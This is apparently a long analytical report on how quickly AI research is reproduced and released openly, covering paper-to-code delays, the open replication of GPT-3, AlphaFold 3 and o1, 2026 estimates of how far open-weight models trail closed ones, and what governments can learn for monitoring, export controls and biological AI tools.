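If only 46% of papers ever get official code, S(t) never falls below 0.54, so the median delay is infinite. Any "average delay" for official code at these conferences therefore describes only a minority of the papers. The share of papers with code after one month, six months, a year and so on is more informative. A tracker could also use these shares to check whether code sharing really declined in 2025, by comparing each conference's papers at the same age.

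Simple averages of the delay between paper and code are especially misleading in a fast-growing field. A paper published two months ago can't have a recorded delay longer than two months. Because the number of AI papers keeps rising, recent papers make up a large part of any collection and pull the average down. The average delay could appear to shrink every year even if nobody released code any faster.

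### How long one researcher took

Raff tried to implement 255 papers. The first study of these attempts recorded only whether each one succeeded. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2020) added how long the attempts took, and its data are one of the few published sets of reproduction times.

The start dates came from Mendeley, a program for organising papers, and the end dates from the GitHub history of JSAT, Raff's machine learning library. Both dates were available for 90 of the 162 successful attempts. The average time between them was 218.8 days and the median was 53.5 days. The average is much higher because a few papers took years, although Raff finished most of them fairly quickly.

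Those figures cover only successes. Raff treated the 93 failures as censored, reasoning that more time might have solved them. Raff had no record of when each attempt was abandoned, so the study assigned 218.8 days to all of them. Using 53.5 days instead changed the exact numbers but not the general results.

By day 54, Raff had finished half of the 90 dated successes. If we include the failures and assume each lasted at least that long, Raff had succeeded in 45 of 183 attempts by then, or about a quarter.

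Raff then used a Cox model, which estimates how each feature of a paper affects the rate at which papers get finished:

λ(t) = λ₀(t) × e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

λ(t), the hazard, is the chance of finishing at time t for a paper that isn't finished yet. λ₀(t) is the same for every paper. Each x is a feature, such as the number of pages, and each β is the weight that the model learns for it. If β is zero, e^β is 1 and the feature makes no difference.

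Papers that Raff rated "excellent" for readability were reproduced at 4.46 times the baseline rate, and those rated "low" at 0.27 times. Raff describes the first figure as finishing 4.46 times sooner, which is true only if the underlying rate stays constant over time. Papers without pseudocode had about twice the baseline rate, and those with a bare list of steps about half. Newer papers were no quicker to reproduce than old ones. Papers whose authors had released code, which Raff avoided reading, had 1.52 times the rate of other papers, but that difference could easily be chance.

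The model was 73% accurate at predicting which of two papers Raff would finish first, compared with 50% for guessing.

Raff's times don't measure how long after publication a paper is implemented, because the clock started when Raff took up the paper, which could be decades later. It also kept running through jobs, holidays and work on other papers, and one person made all the attempts. The study does show how much the times vary, even for a single programmer, and how much a result depends on how failures are counted. Agents have also made the 53.5 days a poor guide to how long the same work would take now.

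### Delays in the Transformers library

Hugging Face's documentation is a more convenient source of dates. A model's page in the Transformers library documentation typically starts with a line giving the dates when the model was released and when the library added it. The page for Mamba, the language model design that took 95 days, has such a line, as do Hugging Face's *Mamba 2* and *Qwen3* pages.

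| Model | Released | Added to Transformers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 1 December 2023 | 5 March 2024 | 95 days |
| Mamba 2 | 31 May 2024 | 6 August 2024 | 67 days |
| Qwen3 | 29 April 2025 | 31 March 2025 | −29 days |

Three models are far too few for a general estimate, and their average delay of 44 days isn't close to any of the individual delays. Delays across the whole library vary much more. The library added OpenAI's gpt-oss on the day of its release, but it added SAM-HQ, a model that outlines objects in images, in April 2025, almost two years after the June 2023 paper.

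Qwen3's negative delay is correct. *New Model Additions*, the notes for version 4.51.0 of Transformers, announced that the library included the Qwen3 architecture but that the models were not out yet. For about a month, people could read Qwen3's design and build a copy with random weights, but not get the trained model. A company that wants its model to work everywhere on the day of release may well publish the code first.

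A script in Hugging Face's library, *add_dates.py*, fills in both dates. It takes the date of addition from the first recorded change to a file that every current model folder contains. For the release date, it normally uses the publication date of the first paper linked on the page. It keeps any release date already on the page, and if there is no paper, somebody has to enter a date by hand.

The dates of addition are reliable to within about a day, but the "released" date may be when the paper came out, as for Mamba, or when the models did, as for Qwen3. If the first link on a page leads to a paper on some other model, the script will use that paper's date unless somebody notices. Calculating delays for all of the library's more than 400 architectures would require checking what each release date refers to.

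The bigger limitation is that Transformers rarely has the first implementation of a model. Mamba's creators have their own repository, and the library's version uses their original high-speed code. So the 95 days measure how long Mamba took to become easy to use alongside hundreds of other models, which happened after its code was first public. Being in the library helps a model spread, since many programmers never look outside it, but support may still be incomplete when a model is added. The Mamba 2 page uses a model from the French company Mistral as its example because the library didn't yet support the original Mamba 2 checkpoints.

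The library also has no page or date for papers that nobody added, so an average over all its pages would have the same flaw as the 2.2 months. To fix that, a tracker would have to start from a list of papers, look up which ones had reached the library and treat the rest as censored.

Hugging Face's *Models Timeline* is an interactive chart of the same collection. Users can filter it by task, data type or the period when the library added the models. It is useful for seeing, for instance, when audio models became common in Transformers, but it doesn't show how long each one took to reach the library.

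### Comparing totals

Researchers can compare the monthly counts of new papers and repositories even when nobody has matched one to the other. Chidambaram and colleagues did this for Anthropic's protocol, using 802 publications and 33,319 repositories. New repositories jumped in March 2025, and publications began to climb in April. Both monthly counts peaked in March 2026, at 4,026 repositories and 136 publications.

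We can't tell from the totals whether any repository implements any paper, so we can't conclude that code followed papers, or papers followed code, by about a month. Both lines may have risen because of the same outside events, such as AI companies adopting the protocol. Of the repositories, 93.7% use the protocol to build something, for example to let a language model search someone's email. Only 1.5% propose or extend a protocol, which is the closest thing here to a new design.

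The shared peak in March is doubtful too, because the apparent decline afterwards is another effect of counting too early. The researchers collected their data in June 2026 and included only repositories with at least three stars, three contributors or 50 recorded changes. Many repositories from April and May hadn't had time to reach any of those thresholds, and databases hadn't yet indexed some of the papers.

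Total uploads of models have grown even faster. According to AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025), Hugging Face took more than 1,000 days to reach a million models, counting from March 2022, when AI World's records start, and only 335 more days to reach two million. Few of these can be new architectures, since so many are fine-tuned copies of other models. The number of uploads reflects how many people are adapting models, and it could double again even if no new papers reached open code.

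In the protocol's totals, the midpoint of the repositories' creation dates came before the midpoint of the publications, by 102 days in biomedicine and 23 days in finance. Chidambaram and colleagues caution that two fields are too few to establish a pattern, and writing and publishing a paper takes time even when the work behind it is finished. But in a field where programmers usually write the code before the paper, a tracker that starts from papers will find many of the first implementations only by looking at code older than the papers.

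## From publication to an open equivalent: GPT-3, AlphaFold 3 and reasoning models

Programmers could have written the code for OpenAI's GPT-3 within days of its paper, but nearly two years passed before researchers elsewhere could download a language model that did about as well. The wait was about four months for both AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of biological molecules, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, even though OpenAI never published a design for o1 that others could copy. A good description of a model is only a small part of what outsiders need to match it.

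### GPT-3

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. The paper described the training method, the settings and the architecture, which is nearly the same as GPT-2's. OpenAI did not release the weights or the training code, but it let selected users send text to the model through an API.

Ben Cottier traced what happened next in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published in late 2022. Cottier studied nine models, including GPT-3 itself, and classed seven as "GPT-3-like". These models predict text, use all their weights for every prediction, and took at least 10²³ calculations to train. The main dates are:

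| Date | Event | Time since the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | DeepMind has Gopher, a better model | 7 months |
| December 2021 | DeepMind publishes Gopher | 18 months |
| February 2022 | EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, releases the smaller GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 months |
| May 2022 | Meta releases OPT-175B, about as good as GPT-3 | 23 months |
| July 2022 | BigScience, an international project, releases BLOOM for anyone to download | 25 months |

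The seven-month figure comes from a date in the Gopher paper, which DeepMind published a year after it had the model. Someone tracking publications in December 2020 would not have known that anyone had passed GPT-3.

Cottier knew of only two projects that set out to replicate GPT-3. EleutherAI's stopped at 20 billion weights, about a ninth of GPT-3's 175 billion. Meta's succeeded, and Cottier estimated what it took:

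| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Computing cost including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

The ranges are Cottier's 90% confidence intervals. Meta's final run cost about a seventh as much as OpenAI's, even though it apparently involved more computation. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models, lists 4.3 × 10²³ operations for OPT-175B and 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3. Much of the saving came from better chips. Nvidia's A100s, which Meta used, are up to six times as efficient as the V100s OpenAI used.

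Meta released OPT-175B 704 days after the GPT-3 paper, so the 78-day project to build it accounts for only about a ninth of the delay. For most of that time, nobody with enough chips and engineers had decided to build a copy and give it away.

Cottier ranks computing power as the biggest obstacle, followed by engineering skill. In a typical project, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries and about 31 times as much as collecting the raw training data, though both ratios are very uncertain. A larger computing budget could partly make up for a lack of skill. A team with $2 million to spend on computing could afford few failed runs, so it needed staff and hardware that only the top three to seven labs had. With $10 million, about four people with two years' relevant experience between them might have been enough.

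Training code mattered much less. Cottier's best guess is that the lack of open code delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta by two weeks. Publishing all of a model's settings saved a replicator perhaps 8% of the computing cost. These estimates are rough, but even if they are several times too low, missing code explains only a small part of the 23 months.

Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier thinks they mainly lacked the knowledge that such a large language model would be so useful, and they learned this from OpenAI's paper.

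By the time Meta released OPT-175B, other organisations had built nine GPT-3-like models through ordinary research, but none had made the weights widely available. If one had, the delay between GPT-3's publication and an open equivalent would have been shorter, even with no change in any developer's capabilities. Meta and BigScience released their models partly in reaction to this secrecy. French research agencies also paid for about €3 million of computing that BigScience relied on.

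Calling OPT-175B an openly available equal of GPT-3 is generous about both its availability and its performance. Researchers had to ask Meta for the weights, and Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of them could get approval. OPT-175B also scored about 2% worse than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, which only just met Cottier's 2% threshold for equality. Cottier admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

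Anyone could download BLOOM, but it wasn't a replica of GPT-3. Cottier was 90% confident that, as of 15 November 2022, no model was both uncontroversially better than GPT-3 and immediately downloadable by anyone. By that standard, the delay had passed 29 months without ending, so survival analysis would treat it as censored. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, whose 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most of the tests in Meta's paper. Meta again restricted the weights to approved researchers, but somebody leaked them about a week later.

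These releases let many more people use such a model. Cottier estimated that running BLOOM for a day, long enough to produce 150 million words, would cost about $240 in computing. Hundreds or thousands of people could do that, while only a handful of well-funded companies and their partners could have trained the model.

### AlphaFold 3

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, by Abramson, Adler and colleagues, introduced the model in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind or its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs. AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of proteins. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs. It replaces AlphaFold 2's Evoformer module with a simpler one called the Pairformer, as *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold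 3* explains.

The AlphaFold 3 paper described the method in detail and included pseudocode, but came without code or weights. Scientists could use the model only through a website, for non-commercial work. They complained that they couldn't reproduce the work, and DeepMind soon promised an open version within half a year, according to a *Nature* news report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Elofsson's *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* reports that the website was still the only way to use the model during CASP16, the 2024 round of the field's main prediction contest.

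Isomorphic Labs announced the release of AlphaFold 3's code and weights for academic use on 11 November 2024, 187 days after the paper. An addendum to the paper followed on 27 November, so a tracker that took the release date from the journal would be 16 days late.

The released code covers only inference, and its Creative Commons licence forbids commercial use and requires anyone who shares a modified version to keep the same terms. Scientists must request the weights through Google's *AlphaFold 3* form, and Google grants access at its "sole discretion". Approved users may use only a copy they received directly from Google. Drug companies therefore still had nothing they could use, although drug discovery is one of the main reasons to want the model.

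By then, two outside teams had already released their own versions, and others soon followed:

| Version | Developer | First release or report | What the developer released |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | August 2024 | Inference code and weights for non-commercial use |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a US start-up | September 2024 | Inference code and weights, at first for non-commercial use and later under Apache 2.0 |
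| Boltz-1 | Researchers at MIT | November 2024 | Training code, inference code and weights, including for commercial use |
| Protenix | ByteDance | January 2025 (technical report) | Training code, inference code and weights, now under Apache 2.0 |
| OpenFold3 | OpenFold, a research consortium | October 2025 | A preview, with code and weights under Apache 2.0 |

Baidu's technical report on HelixFold3 came out on 30 August 2024, 114 days after the AlphaFold 3 paper, and reported comparable accuracy on proteins, DNA, RNA and common small molecules. Chai-1 followed ten days later. Chai Discovery compared it with AlphaFold 3 on PoseBusters, a test of how well a model places a small molecule against a protein. A prediction succeeds if the molecule's atoms are, on average, within two ångströms (roughly the width of an atom) of their true positions. Chai Discovery reported a success rate of 77%,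 against 76% for AlphaFold 3. The test has 428 cases, so the difference is about four molecules. This is good evidence that the two models were close, but it doesn't show that Chai-1 was better.

The Boltz-1 team also reported accuracy on par with AlphaFold 3, and the Protenix team reported strong results on several kinds of molecule. OpenFold called its release a preview because the model didn't yet match AlphaFold 3 on every kind of molecule.

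All these comparisons came from developers with an interest in the result. In FoldBench, a later test with 1,522 structures, outside researchers found AlphaFold 3 was the most accurate model on most tasks. It is therefore fair to call the early versions comparable on the tests their developers reported, and 114 days is the shortest defensible figure for the delay. Someone who needed equal accuracy on every kind of molecule would have waited much longer.

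Training Boltz-1 took little computation by the standards of language models. According to the Boltz-1 paper, the MIT team trained its model for 68,000 steps of 128 examples each, while DeepMind used nearly 150,000 steps of 256. That is about 8.7 million examples against 38 million, and the team estimated that AlphaFold 3 had needed roughly four times the computing time. The main training data was free, since biologists deposit the structures they determine in the public Protein Data Bank. Outsiders could also build on AlphaFold 2, because DeepMind had released its code in 2021 and several groups had spent years rebuilding and improving it.

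DeepMind's restrictions may even have encouraged competition. Drug companies wanted a model like AlphaFold 3 but couldn't use the original, so a start-up had a good reason to build its own.

### o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Open-R1

A reasoning model works through a problem in a long series of written steps before it answers. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 that December. It published test scores and charts showing that the model improved with more reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and with more time spent reasoning. OpenAI kept the architecture, size, training data and training recipe secret, so nobody could have implemented o1 from what it published. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

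The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with weights under the permissive MIT licence and a paper on how it had trained the model. The architecture was that of DeepSeek-V3, a model it had released a few weeks earlier. The new part was the training. DeepSeek gave the model maths and programming problems whose answers a program could check, had it write a group of answers to each, and scored each answer against the rest of its group:

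A = (r − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

Here r is an answer's reward and A is its advantage. Suppose the model writes four answers to a maths problem and only one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58, so training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Training this way on many problems taught the model to write longer reasoning and to check its own work. DeepSeek used further stages, including some training on written examples, to make the reasoning readable and the model more useful for other tasks.

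R1 arrived 130 days after September's o1-preview, the first public demonstration of the technique, and 46 days after December's full o1, the model DeepSeek compared R1 with.

On DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1. It scored lower than o1 on graduate-level science questions, with 71.5% against 75.7%. Epoch AI combines many such tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is 142.8 for o1 and 142.2 for the improved R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025. The uncertainty on each score is several points, so the two models could well be equal, but even the later R1 wouldn't qualify as an open equivalent if a tracker required a strictly higher score.

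DeepSeek later said the extra training cost about $294,000 and used 512 Nvidia H800 chips. That figure doesn't include the final training run for V3, which DeepSeek put at about $5.6 million, or the company's spending on earlier experiments, staff and chips. Another team might have been able to make R1 for $294,000, but only if it already had a model like V3.

Some of the capability may also have come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on those models' outputs. DeepSeek said that it hadn't done so deliberately, though V3's training data included web pages containing text written by OpenAI's models. If training on these outputs did help, the 130 days partly measure how fast a company can learn from a rival's product, and are weaker evidence of how fast it could have made the same progress alone.

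DeepSeek didn't release R1's training code or data, so the model was only partly open. Within days, Hugging Face started Open-R1, a public project to rebuild the missing parts in three stages. It planned to recreate first the small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, then the reinforcement learning, and finally the whole training sequence that turns an ordinary language model into a reasoning model. Hugging Face completed the first stage on 26 May 2025, 126 days after R1's release. It published 350,000 checked solutions written by R1 and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on them, which performed about as well as DeepSeek's small model of the same size.

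That is a much smaller achievement than rebuilding R1, because Open-R1's model was trained on R1's answers and couldn't have existed if DeepSeek had kept the weights private. R1 also lacks a full account of its training data, which is typical. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none with such an account.

### How far behind are open models in 2026?

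Recent estimates put open-weight models about three to ten months behind closed ones. The estimates differ mostly because they are based on different tests and definitions of catching up.

The newest estimate of how far open models trail closed ones comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026). Raschka took the best open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first scored as high. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka gives no margin of error.

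The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. It has since grown by 29 days, because an open leader falls another day behind each day until a better open model replaces it. An estimate made on release days will therefore be smaller than an average over all days. If a new leader appeared every 60 days and was always 64 days behind at release, the average would be about 94 days.

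Epoch AI found that the best open model was four months behind, or eight ECI points (90% confidence interval of 7 to 11), when averaged over days from January to late May 2026. It counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the scores. Under this lenient rule, Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6, could count as having caught up with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, because both scores are so uncertain. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the gap grew to six months. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

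Open models trail closed ones by more on tests that developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) used 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, and set thresholds on each, usually every five percentage points. It measured the time from when a closed model first crossed a threshold to when an open model did. Across about 110 measurements, the latest gap was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The likely reason is that developers of open models train more heavily for public tests, or fail to remove the questions from their training data.

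Private tests may overstate the gap, though. To protect the questions, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may work slightly worse than the originals. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in one of the private tests. The true gap may therefore be somewhat under eight to ten months. However, companies with many paying users probably train on a wider range of real tasks, which would make the gap larger at work than on tests.

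CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the same difference when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the tests in DeepSeek's own report, the model looked about two months behind the leading American models. On the nine tests CAISI had chosen before seeing the results, the model did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI combined the tests with a method from school examinations, in which the chance that model i solves task j is

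p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The method estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the results, and CAISI gave each of its five subject areas equal weight. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best model tested, scored 1,260, each give or take 28. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The eight months is a comparison of Chinese and American models, not of open and closed ones in general.

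The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, on hacking and other cybersecurity tasks. The model did about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on longer tasks. That is a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten in AISI's earlier tests. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar gap for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

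Mozilla instead compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in the time a skilled person would need. It estimated that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. It also found that the task length of closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so the leading closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)) as the leading open model can.

| Estimate | Period or date | What it compares | Gap |
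|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Best open and closed models on one index | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Average on a combined index | 4 months, or 6 with a stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Thresholds on public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Thresholds on private tests | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading US models | About 8 months |
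| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cybersecurity tasks | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity tasks | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |

The estimates in the table come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap halved between April and December. Four to eight months is a reasonable summary for most of 2026, with the lower end for public tests and the upper end for private ones. All these estimates compare released models. Companies may have had better unreleased ones, as DeepMind did with Gopher for a year.

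We can measure how long open developers took to match the closed models of early 2026, but not how long they will take to match today's. An average of completed gaps also leaves out any closed model so far ahead that no open model ever catches up.

### What set the pace

Cost explains much of the difference between the first two cases. Only a few organisations could afford to train a copy of GPT-3 in 2020, whereas a university group with generous access to chips could train something like AlphaFold 3.

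R1 fits this pattern less neatly because it depended on a model that cost millions of dollars. DeepSeek was fast because it had already paid for that model and had a team that knew how to train it. The delay for o1 began when OpenAI showed that the technique worked, but DeepSeek had begun preparing long before. The teams that reproduced AlphaFold 3 also had years of experience with AlphaFold 2. In 2020, by contrast, few people outside the biggest labs had trained a language model even a tenth of the size of GPT-3.

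Data was a minor obstacle in all three cases. Text for GPT-3 was easy to collect, protein structures were public, and DeepSeek could generate its own training examples for problems with checkable answers. That may be changing. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed labs can now improve their models with feedback from people who use them at work, which most open developers can't easily collect. It also predicts that Chinese open-weight labs will run short of money and that their models will show the effect three to nine months later. The first argument seems stronger if the gap between open and closed models really is wider on private tests, but nobody has separated the effect of user feedback from that of computing power.

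Each of these delays ended when a company chose to give a model away. Meta, Baidu and DeepSeek could have sold access instead. The open equivalents would then have come later, or perhaps never, even though outsiders would have known how to build the same things.

### What a tracker would have seen

A tracker that matched papers to code would have recorded some of this history and missed much of the rest:

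| Model | What a search for its code would have found | First open model of roughly equal performance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | An official repository from around the time of the paper, with samples and data but no model code | OPT-175B, after 704 days |
| AlphaFold 3 | Phil Wang's independent rewrite, begun within weeks | HelixFold3, after 114 days |
| o1 | No implementation, because there was no published design | DeepSeek-R1, after 130 days |

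For GPT-3, a careless tracker would have reported official code immediately. A more careful one would have rejected the official repository and used the open code for GPT-2 instead, which needed only small changes and predated the GPT-3 paper. The implementation delay would then have been close to zero or negative, but the equivalence delay was almost two years.

The record for AlphaFold 3 would have been the most useful of the three. AlphaFold 3 had a detailed paper, and outside teams named it as the model they were trying to match, so ordinary links would have led to most of the versions. The tracker would still have needed test results to distinguish Wang's early code from a model that a biologist could use.

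The method fails for o1. R1's paper compares R1 with o1, but a list of links would record this only as a mention. DeepSeek's repository for R1 contains the paper and instructions but no model code, so a filter for empty repositories would discard it. The configuration file published with the weights gives the architecture as DeepSeek-V3's, so a program that recognises architectures would list R1 as another set of weights for a known design. Although each of these entries would be correct, a government relying on them would have missed the most important open release of that winter.

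## What governments can and cannot learn from the record

### Watching open models

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to leave open-weight models unrestricted for the time being but monitor them closely. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

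NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence about models, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when a model crosses one. In an example from its appendix, someone with a specialised master's degree could use a language model to make a weapon, with materials from a supplier that faces no legal restrictions. Officials should then consider restricting either that class of model or the materials.

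Among other things, NTIA wanted measurements of the "policymaking runway", the time between leading closed models gaining a capability and open-weight models gaining it. This is equivalence delay applied to a capability instead of a particular model. NTIA reasoned that restrictions work best before any open-weight model has the capability, because removing it afterwards may be impossible.

Governments have begun to measure how far open-weight models trail the leading ones. CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it the most capable Chinese model yet, but still behind the leading American models. CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and the British AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to eight months.

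President Biden's executive order on AI called for NTIA's study on 30 October 2023, and NTIA published its advice nine months later. At the pace AISI measured in 2026, open models would have matched a new hacking skill before a study that long was finished. This is a good argument for NTIA's idea of choosing thresholds and responses in advance. NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them, and that monitoring would be expensive for both the government and small AI companies.

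Tests of the models measure the runway directly, so paper-code links add little to those measurements. The links are more useful for deciding which models to test. NTIA lists ten factors that officials should consider. A tracker could supply a model's number of weights, its architecture, the kinds of data it handles, and some evidence of who can get it. Tests and experts would still be needed to establish the model's capabilities and the harm it might do.

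Size alone is a poor criterion for selecting models. The executive order singled out models with tens of billions of parameters, but NTIA points out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, which is too small to qualify, beats the much larger Llama 2 70B on several tests.

### When is a technology "already public"?

Export rules often exempt published information. The US Export Administration Regulations don't cover most unclassified technology and software that is available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, for instance in a journal or on a public website. China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, but its draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*.

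These exemptions are practical, since an export licence can't keep a foreign company from getting something it can download. But to apply an exemption, an official has to know exactly what was public, and on what date.

Suppose a country had put AlphaGenome on its control list, and a company there wanted to send the trained model abroad in September 2025. A search would have found DeepMind's preprint and Wang's unfinished rewrite, but no trained weights. The architecture was already public to the extent that the preprint described it. By February 2026, the official code was also public and DeepMind had released the weights. Whether an export is already public therefore depends on whether it is the design, the code or the weights, and a tracker needs a separate date for each.

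Mistakes in the record could make export controls too loose or too strict. If a tracker lists a mention as an implementation, an exporter could claim the exemption for technology that nobody has released. If it misses a faithful implementation, officials might require a licence for technology that foreigners already have, which would burden domestic companies without protecting anything.

Even a detailed paper may omit the valuable part. The paper on the image model with the hidden sigmoid published most of the design, but not the sigmoid. Until the code came out, a company that told a foreign customer about the sigmoid would have been sharing unpublished information. An official who had only matched the paper to the right repository could not have known this. Finding such omissions requires comparing the paper with the code, as Baumgärtner and Gurevych did using language models.

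Officials need to check dates more carefully than researchers do, because an exporter has a reason to make code look older than it is. They should rely on a dated copy in Software Heritage's archive rather than the repository's own dates.

The American exclusion also requires that people be free to pass the material on. The AlphaFold 3 paper clearly qualifies, but the weights probably don't, because approved users aren't allowed to share them. A tracker that recorded "weights available" without the terms of access would mislead an export official.

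American export rules already treat a description differently from a ready-to-use file in one case. Since 2020, files that a 3D printer or similar machine can use directly to make a firearm have remained under export control even when somebody posts them online. A government that wanted a similar line for AI would need to distinguish between papers, working code and trained models. The levels of fidelity could help it do that, but they couldn't settle the legal question of whether an outsider's rewrite makes the inventor's own version public.

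### Counting open tools in biology

Some AI tools for biology design proteins or predict how mutations change a virus. They can speed up work on drugs and vaccines, but a few might help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Rules written for chatbots could easily miss these tools. Several governments have considered reporting requirements for models trained with very large amounts of computing power, but GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that computing power may be a poor guide to the risks of biological tools. Researchers have therefore tried to list the tools directly.

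Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* is the most detailed survey of openness, covering 1,196 models released since September 2024. Epoch AI searched three academic databases and found about 34,000 candidate papers. It used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to label each paper "Yes", "No" or "Maybe" for whether its title and abstract presented a relevant model. It then used a language model to screen the full text of the papers that passed, and another, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to record details such as the training data and what the developers had released, with quotations as evidence.

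| What the developers released | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Inference code | 58% |
| Training data | 46% |
| Training code | 28% |
| Weights | 23% |
| Access only through an API | 3.8% |

These figures are probably somewhat high. Researchers reviewed all the details for only 72 prominent models, and for the rest, Gemini relied on the text of the papers. Some of the links in those papers must be dead or empty, as many were in the AI conference papers that Hicsonmez and colleagues checked.

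Only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguards, such as removing dangerous viruses from the training data or restricting who could use the model. The share was 95% for leading general-purpose language models and 1.4% for all other models. A safeguard may also be easy to undo. If a developer leaves viruses out of the training data but releases the weights, somebody else can train the model on them.

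A second survey, the Global Risk Index, tries to rank the danger. The research institute RAND Europe and its partners found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and scored 57 of the most advanced (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). They considered how useful each tool's capabilities would be for misuse, and how mature and available the tool was. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 as "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 as "Amber", meaning they should be assessed case by case.

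The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the most quoted result, that 61.5% of the high-risk tools were fully open source. This figure is less precise than it sounds because it represents eight of the 13 tools in the red group, and one more or one fewer open tool would change it by almost eight percentage points. The scoring also took availability into account, so open tools were more likely to end up in the red group. The result is good evidence that some worrying tools are freely available, but weak evidence that they are more open than other tools.

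Others may be able to recreate a tool that was never released. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to approximate restricted tools from published papers, documentation and open-source software. A detailed paper without code is therefore less reassuring to officials than it would have been a few years ago, though an AI agent that writes the code may still lack the data or skill to make it work well.

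### Does anyone use released models?

A model that anyone can download may have no users. In *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of use among the 2.56 million models on Hugging Face on 3 February 2026. The site also hosts Spaces, small web applications and demonstrations that can list the models they use. Only 57,414 models, or 2.24%, were listed by at least one Space.

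Use was also very concentrated. The top 10% of the listed models accounted for 79.8% of the 667,817 links between models and Spaces. Models in this group averaged about 93 links each, while the rest averaged fewer than three. Over 90% of the links in recent years came from Spaces that belonged to someone other than the model's owner, so developers demonstrating their own models don't explain the pattern.

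Models in the other 97.76% may still be in use, because most Spaces don't list their models and the data leave out private use, use through an API and anything hosted elsewhere. The data would not include a criminal running an open model on a laptop, for example. Many of the 2.56 million models are fine-tuned copies, so the 2.24% figure doesn't show what share of architectures people use.

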